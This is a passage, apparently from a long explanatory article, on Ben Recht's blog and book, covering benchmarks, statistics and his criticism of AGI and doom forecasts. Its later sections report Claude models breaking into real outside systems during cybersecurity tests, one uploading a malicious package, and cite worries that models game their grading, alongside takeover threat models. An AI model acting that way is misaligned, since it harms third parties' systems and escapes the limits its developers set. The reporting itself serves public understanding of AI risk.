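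Part of the reason may be that models resemble each other. If two models give the same answers on 95 percent of the images, only the other 5 percent can make their scores differ, so testing the second model adds little risk of a misleading result by chance. This probably isn't the whole explanation. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says it is unclear why benchmarks should give reliable rankings when researchers use them so heavily.

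Rebuilding a test set checks whether a ranking holds on new examples of the same task, not on different tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) showed that changing the tasks in a benchmark can significantly change which algorithm looks best. With language models, the training data can also include the test questions, which is called contamination, and the formula above doesn't help when that happens. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* lists contamination among several real faults of benchmarks, but also calls the 2019 experiments the cleanest evidence that benchmarks work in practice. The lab concludes that both sides are right because they want different things from a benchmark score. The 2019 experiments are strong evidence for image classifiers, but they don't show that a chatbot's score is reliable when the test answers are online.

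Recht distinguishes comparing methods from judging a product, and he doesn't expect a leaderboard to settle what generative AI is worth. He wrote that coders' experiences and managers' "fever dreams" decide the reputation of coding agents, and that people will judge the technology by whether they pay for it.

### Statistics as rules for institutions

Recht thinks governments and medical journals rely on inferential statistics, even though it helps so little in building predictors, because institutions need rules. He opens "The Quantification Trap", a spring 2026 post listed by Reletter, by saying that a complex society needs a shared language because experts on the ground have to summarize messy situations for distant decision makers. Numbers can serve as that language even when they are poor predictions. Recht told his forecasting students that nobody can predict the cost of a policy accurately,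 but that agreeing to use numbers gives officials a common basis for decisions.

Suppose a regulator announces that it will approve a drug if a useless one would produce such a good result in at most 2.5 percent of trials. Of 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would get through. The regulator knows how often its rule will let a useless drug pass, and the company knows before the trial what it has to show. But neither learns how likely a particular approved drug is to work, because that also depends on how many of the drugs submitted were any good. The test works well as a procedure for settling disputes but less well as a way of finding out what is true, and it deals only with groups. Recht wrote in another post that spring that maximizing the welfare of populations requires "the erasure of individuals".

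His book *The Irrational Decision*, which Princeton University Press published on 10 March 2026, takes this line of thought back to the 1940s. According to Ingram Academic's summary, mathematicians set out to design computers as ideal rational agents and settled on a peculiar definition of rationality, in which every decision is a statistical question of risk. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* describes Recht's target as the dominance of mathematical decision making, not all use of it, and compares the approach to a hammer that people also use to turn screws.

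Kun (2026), a regular reader of arg min, wrote one of the better-informed reviews. He agrees with the core argument and sets out Recht's test for when a problem suits a mathematical solution. The goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the problem must be expressible as an optimization, and the people affected must agree that such a solution is good enough. For all other problems, Recht wants moral values and human expertise to guide the decision, and society to keep the power to change rules that stop working.

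Kun's main objection is that the book has little to do with computers, despite its subtitle, *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*. Its examples of failure come mostly from medicine and public policy, and people could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. One of its success stories, the algorithm that matches new doctors with US hospitals, was also in use for nearly fifty years before computers took over in 1997. Until then, the matching took a seven-hour day of phone calls. Kun would have liked current examples, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

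Kun also doubts that Recht's test is sufficient. He works on compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. A compiler's goals are clear and measurable, but optimizing a whole program at once would take too long, so engineers rely on rules of thumb.

Recht's autumn seminar partly answers the complaint about computers, since nobody could have run the Imperial College simulation by hand. It is harder to answer another of Kun's criticisms, that Recht suggests there are ways of knowing besides formal science but never explains what they are. The best example may already be in the blog's series on how researchers discovered vitamins before anyone had formalized statistics. Recht had meant this history to be a core part of the book but left it out because it took place too early. Kun thinks he should have kept it.

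Other reviewers were warmer. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho (2026), in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]* wrote that Recht had clearly articulated a thought Cho had never managed to put into words. Hedgecock, reviewing the book for the Morning Star in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, found it entertaining and useful, and much less impassioned than Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 attack on computer-based judgment.

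### Who reads it

No subscriber count is public, so the size of the audience is unclear. Reletter shows its estimate only to paying users. In June 2026 its free page showed between 12 and 66 reactions on each of the five latest posts. The forecasting retrospective had 29 likes and one comment within a couple of days. These counts are a poor measure of how many people read a newsletter that arrives by email.

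There is better evidence about who some of the readers are. The one comment on the retrospective came from Johan Ugander, who studies social networks. He connected metrical determinism to "wicked problems", which can't be stated separately from their solutions. He noted that a 1957 operations research textbook had treated stating a problem and solving it as separate phases, and that machine learning has made a lot of progress by blurring them. His comment is a useful addition to Recht's account because it suggests that researchers often revise the goal as they go and are less trapped by their metrics than Recht implies. Recht also expects colleagues to argue with him. When he used the term "classical inferential statistics" in 2025, he predicted that Siva Balakrishnan would get mad at him about it.

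The statistician Cosma Shalizi had planned to turn a talk on generative AI and intellectual tradition into a blog post. On 20 March 2026 he wrote in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* that Recht had "just scooped me, in the most generous way possible", and sent his readers to arg min instead.

Most of these people are academics or programmers who broadly share Recht's interests, so they are weak evidence of whether he has influenced people outside that circle or persuaded statisticians who disagree with him. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo took up questions from Recht in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), but he had asked them in person at a conference at Emory University.

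## Criticism of AGI and doom forecasts, 2025-2026

Recht's criticism of AI forecasts grew out of a reading list he made in 2019 for people who knew nothing about AI and for new graduate students who had heard only one side of the story. The list deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work that people do, and with superintelligence, which would do that work far better than anyone. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) revisited the list's four pieces and said their criticisms were still valid.

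In 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang responded to Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that companies already pursue growth this single-mindedly, and that tech executives fear such a machine because they imagine it behaving as they do. Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk in 2016 about *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI might escape human control. Some of Cegłowski's objections were about machines. For example, he argued that intelligence alone isn't enough to get your way, since no genius can reason a cat into its carrier. Others were about the people who believe AI might escape control and how much the idea flatters them.

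The other two pieces are more academic. The historian Stephanie Dick described how people have redefined intelligence as their technology changed. David Leslie reviewed a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell for *Nature*. Recht says Leslie caught the AI safety crowd fear-mongering in the language of science.

Recht wrote that all four pieces came before GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In fact, Dick's essay came out that July and Leslie's review that October. His main point still holds, because ChatGPT was three years away. But as Recht said, the readings are more about the people who make AI than about the technology. They may explain why engineers believe in superintelligence, but they don't show whether anyone can build it.

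In 2025 Recht posted the list as a comment on Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which traced how the definition of AGI had changed over decades. An early definition required self-understanding and the ability to learn new kinds of problems. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that beat humans at most economically valuable work, and its contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Sun concluded that AGI is more a worldview than a technology, and that people won't agree on when it has arrived.

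Recht complained that skeptics were underrepresented in the debate. He called himself an AGI skeptic, but said he disagreed with almost everything written by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and François Chollet, three of the best-known doubters. He didn't explain why in his comment. Sun replied that she had only meant to describe the believers, and asked him to blog about it.

He did so later that year, in "Maybe Just Believing in AGI Makes AGI Real". In a passage he has since quoted, he wrote that the imagined AGI has the values of Silicon Valley's founders, funders and engineers. It gathers resources, optimizes constantly and maximizes its reward, and its builders think they are making a more powerful version of themselves. Sun's essay had already answered this kind of criticism well. In a footnote, she wrote that hype-busting "is useful but cannot be the whole game", and that many critics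 had become so afraid of feeding the hype that they no longer tried to anticipate what the technology might do.

### An unpopular industry

In *Less Popular Than Coal*, Recht (2026) turned from the believers to the public and concluded that Americans hate AI. He wrote the post on 4 November, the day after the US elections, when voters around the country seemed to have chosen limits in every one of nearly fifty ballot measures about building data centers. A summer poll had also found that people would rather live near a coal plant than a data center.

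The votes are weaker evidence than that, because someone can use a chatbot every day and still not want a noisy data center next door. Recht anticipated this objection and argued that data centers are the visible sign of an unpopular industry. He also said that high usage doesn't prove people are happy with a product, as with social media in the 2010s.

Recht blamed AI companies for much of their unpopularity. He said they had told people that AI was coming for their jobs, and that prominent employees had gone online to "gleefully exclaim" that there was more than a 10 percent chance their company would kill everyone on earth. In the best-known post of this kind, from September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger was talking about AI in general, not only Anthropic's models.

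A number like Hubinger's is called a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described giving such a number as making it up because there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Recht devoted a week of posts to the subject when Anthropic went public. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, called the company's stock offering the largest in history. Trading began on 19 November.

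### Design documents

Recht's main post that week, *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), published on 17 November, was also a live blog of a class in his forecasting seminar. It compared Bay Area AI forecasters to earlier groups who expected the end of the world. He wrote that the AI group differs from them in its use of computation, which makes a prophecy look objective. His precedent was the population scare of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and *The Limits to Growth* supported similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. Both relied on exponential growth, as the AI forecasts do.

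The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Ehrlich's prediction failed, but *The Limits to Growth* projected that growth would end within a hundred years of 1972, so it's too early to call it a miss. Recht also noted that climate activists talk in much the same way, and that he has more sympathy for them. If a warning based on exponentials and simulations can be right about the climate, a warning about AI shouldn't be dismissed for relying on them.

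Recht then borrowed two arguments about science in politics. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, calls quantified risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris" because they turn a choice about values into a technical question, which shuts out everyone without the approved expertise. Daniel Sarewitz argues that science is badly suited to settling political disputes because every new study gives both sides something new to argue about, and eventually the people in power set the science aside and decide for themselves. These are good reasons not to let forecasters make policy, but they would apply even if every forecast were accurate, so they don't help anyone judge how dangerous AI is.

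Recht's most original claim builds on a distinction between scientists, who try to find out how the world works, and engineers, who try to control it. The more money and authority engineers have, he wrote, the more of the world they can control. He applied this to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors that describes a fast path to superintelligence. In his view, *AI 2027* took its material from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors. He called its predictions "design documents, not forecasts" because they are targets that companies are receiving trillions of dollars to hit.

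He made the same point about Bostrom's book two days later. Bostrom listed six capabilities a rogue AI would need: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Recht thinks Anthropic is working through this list, and Cegłowski had already said the same of Silicon Valley's believers in general.

### Plans as forecasts

Recht is right that forecasters deserve less credit for insight if they only repeated what companies told them. But a plan can also be an accurate forecast. A railway timetable is a plan, and it is the best guide to when the train will come. If *AI 2027* describes what some very rich companies are trying to build, that is a reason to take it more seriously.

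Recht's own example of a prediction that came true supports this. He wrote that Anthropic's 2021 pitch included automating coding, and that the company has since done much to remake software engineering. He called coding agents "amazing technology" and said Anthropic had undeniably built a "Super Stack Overflow", a reference to the website where programmers answer each other's questions. He admitted that none of the four authors on his reading list would have expected the agents to work so well. In his post about the elections, he said that he wouldn't have thought the technology possible five years earlier either. A student who wondered in 2021 whether AI would soon write software would have learned more from Anthropic's pitch than from the reading list.

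Plans often fail, and Recht pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect coding to go this way in 2016, when it was promoting a toolkit for testing reinforcement learning. He gave one serious reason to doubt that the companies can carry out the plan, which is that exponential progress requires exponential resources. If spending on AI started at $1 trillion a year and had to double every year to keep progress going, it would reach $128 trillion after seven years, more than the world now produces in a year.

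The forecasters' answer is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up without a matching rise in spending. It is the most important step in their argument, and the two posts don't rebut it. Recht observed that Bostrom was already using the term in 2014, but the idea's age doesn't show that it's wrong.

The label "design document" also fits only half of *AI 2027*. AI companies want automated coding and automated research. But in a passage quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Recht wrote that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". The companies do say they want very powerful AI, but he gave no evidence that any of them wants AI to kill everyone. Reuters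 reported in September that Anthropic planned to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but a company has a legal reason to disclose risks before it sells shares, whatever its executives want.

Other critics think the warnings are advertising. According to Wennerberg, the technology critic Paris Marx sees the apocalypse as a science fiction story that makes the companies' products seem more powerful and their ordinary harms smaller. The warnings don't seem to deter investors. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". Recht, by contrast, thinks the doomsayers sincerely believe what they say. Either way, motives don't settle whether the systems are dangerous. Tobacco companies had bad motives, but it took studies of smokers to show that cigarettes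 cause cancer.

### Accidents and outside warnings

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

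Recht summed up the summer's incidents by saying that the big AI companies had been caught committing "felonious cybercrimes". It is fair to hold the companies responsible for tests of their own models, but a crime is normally intentional, and nobody had planned these break-ins. The break-ins fit poorly with the idea that AI forecasts merely record what engineers want, because Bostrom's list included hacking and the models hacked systems that Anthropic never meant them to touch.

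The incidents don't show that extinction is likely either, since they involved a human configuration error and people could stop them. In *P(doom)*, the software engineer Armin Ronacher (2026) took a position between the two camps. He doesn't think an agent is close to breaking into a company's infrastructure and copying itself to other computers to survive. But he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic work on such a scale that they can apparently be unaware of what their systems are doing. He worries most about how AI affects everyone who doesn't work on it at such companies.

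Warnings also come from people with no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. His independence makes it hard to dismiss the warning as commercially motivated, though he could still be wrong.

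At the same event Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Recht has spent years warning that people who optimize a score can lose sight of what they wanted it to measure. Christiano applies the same idea to a system that could act on the wrong goal by itself. His argument doesn't depend on a godlike AI, and Recht's two posts from the week of the listing don't discuss it.

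### Scoring a diagnosis

In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht complained that forecasters whose predictions come true get credit for special powers, while critics who correctly see where an imbalance of power will lead get called haters. He said that critics offer a diagnosis rather than a forecast, identifying a cause that leads to a bad outcome if nobody acts on it. He believes this has now happened. In his view, the people at Anthropic have become the "unaligned mechanical god" they feared, because they are rich and powerful, are racing to build data centers, and use their lawyers to steer policy.

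A diagnosis of this kind contains a conditional forecast that the harm will follow if nobody treats the cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election, with conditional ones, such as how a win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The first remaining challenge on his list is whether they can handle conditional ones.

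Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the two possibilities happens. For the same reason, nobody could check Imperial College's figure for how many people would die of COVID-19 if governments did not act. Doctors can compare many patients with the same disease, some treated and some not, but critics can't do the same with AI because there is only one AI industry.

Critics can still state their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to count only the ones that come true. If growth and power drive the companies, as Recht's diagnosis implies, the companies should get richer, fight regulation, and release products even when safety tests go badly. Recht has evidence for the first two. The third did not happen in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after it fell short in alignment tests, a decision Reece called a good sign. This one case doesn't refute the diagnosis,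 since shelving a bad product can also be good business.

Recht is harder on *AI 2027* than on his own side. He called it "Bostrom fan fiction" and said that many of its concrete predictions had already happened when it appeared and many others have not come true. The only miss he named was a predicted 30 percent rise in the stock market in 2026, led by Nvidia. That does look like a miss, since Mowshowitz (2026) wrote a week later, in *AI #196*, that the market had fallen so far that President Trump stepped in to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. But the stock market is a minor part of the scenario, while coding is close to its center. Recht gave *AI 2027* little credit for its coding predictions because coding was in Anthropic's plan, although the critics he recommends had missed it.

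Nobody can yet grade the scenario's main predictions, which are that AI will overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. According to Wennerberg, an update on 10 November 2026 forecasts that an AI able to match an employee of an AI lab will arrive sometime in 2027 if things continue as they are. That forecast is specific enough for readers to check within about a year.

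Forecasts of doom itself are much harder to score. In response to the update, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at perhaps 20 percent that problems with misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war. If a skeptic says 1 percent and the year passes normally, the evidence favors the skeptic by only 1.24 to 1, because Shlegeris gave that outcome a probability of 80 percent and the skeptic gave it 99 percent. A reader who trusted both equally at the start should end the year favoring the skeptic by about 55 to 45. If both repeated their forecasts for five normal years, the odds would reach nearly 3 to 1. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent over a decade works out to about 1 percent a year, so one normal year would be almost no evidence for or against it. This supports Recht's complaint that forecasters of doom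 ask for trust on the basis of their other predictions, but it also means that a normal year is little evidence that the risk is zero.

### The case for open models

Recht ended the week by congratulating his friends at Anthropic, saying that to some extent they deserved their money, and telling them to quit. He wanted them to help build "*truly* open AI models" so that people outside the companies could do safety audits and science in public. This follows from his view that machine learning progressed because researchers shared their data and code. Outside audits would also deal with a problem in the evidence about the break-ins, much of which comes from the companies that ran the tests.

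Whether open models would make people safer depends on which danger matters most. If the main problem is that a few companies have too much power, open models would spread that power. But if it is agents that break into other people's systems, open models would put those agents in many more hands, and developers couldn't take back a downloaded model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Recht's proposal therefore makes most sense to people who already agree with him that concentrated power is the main problem.
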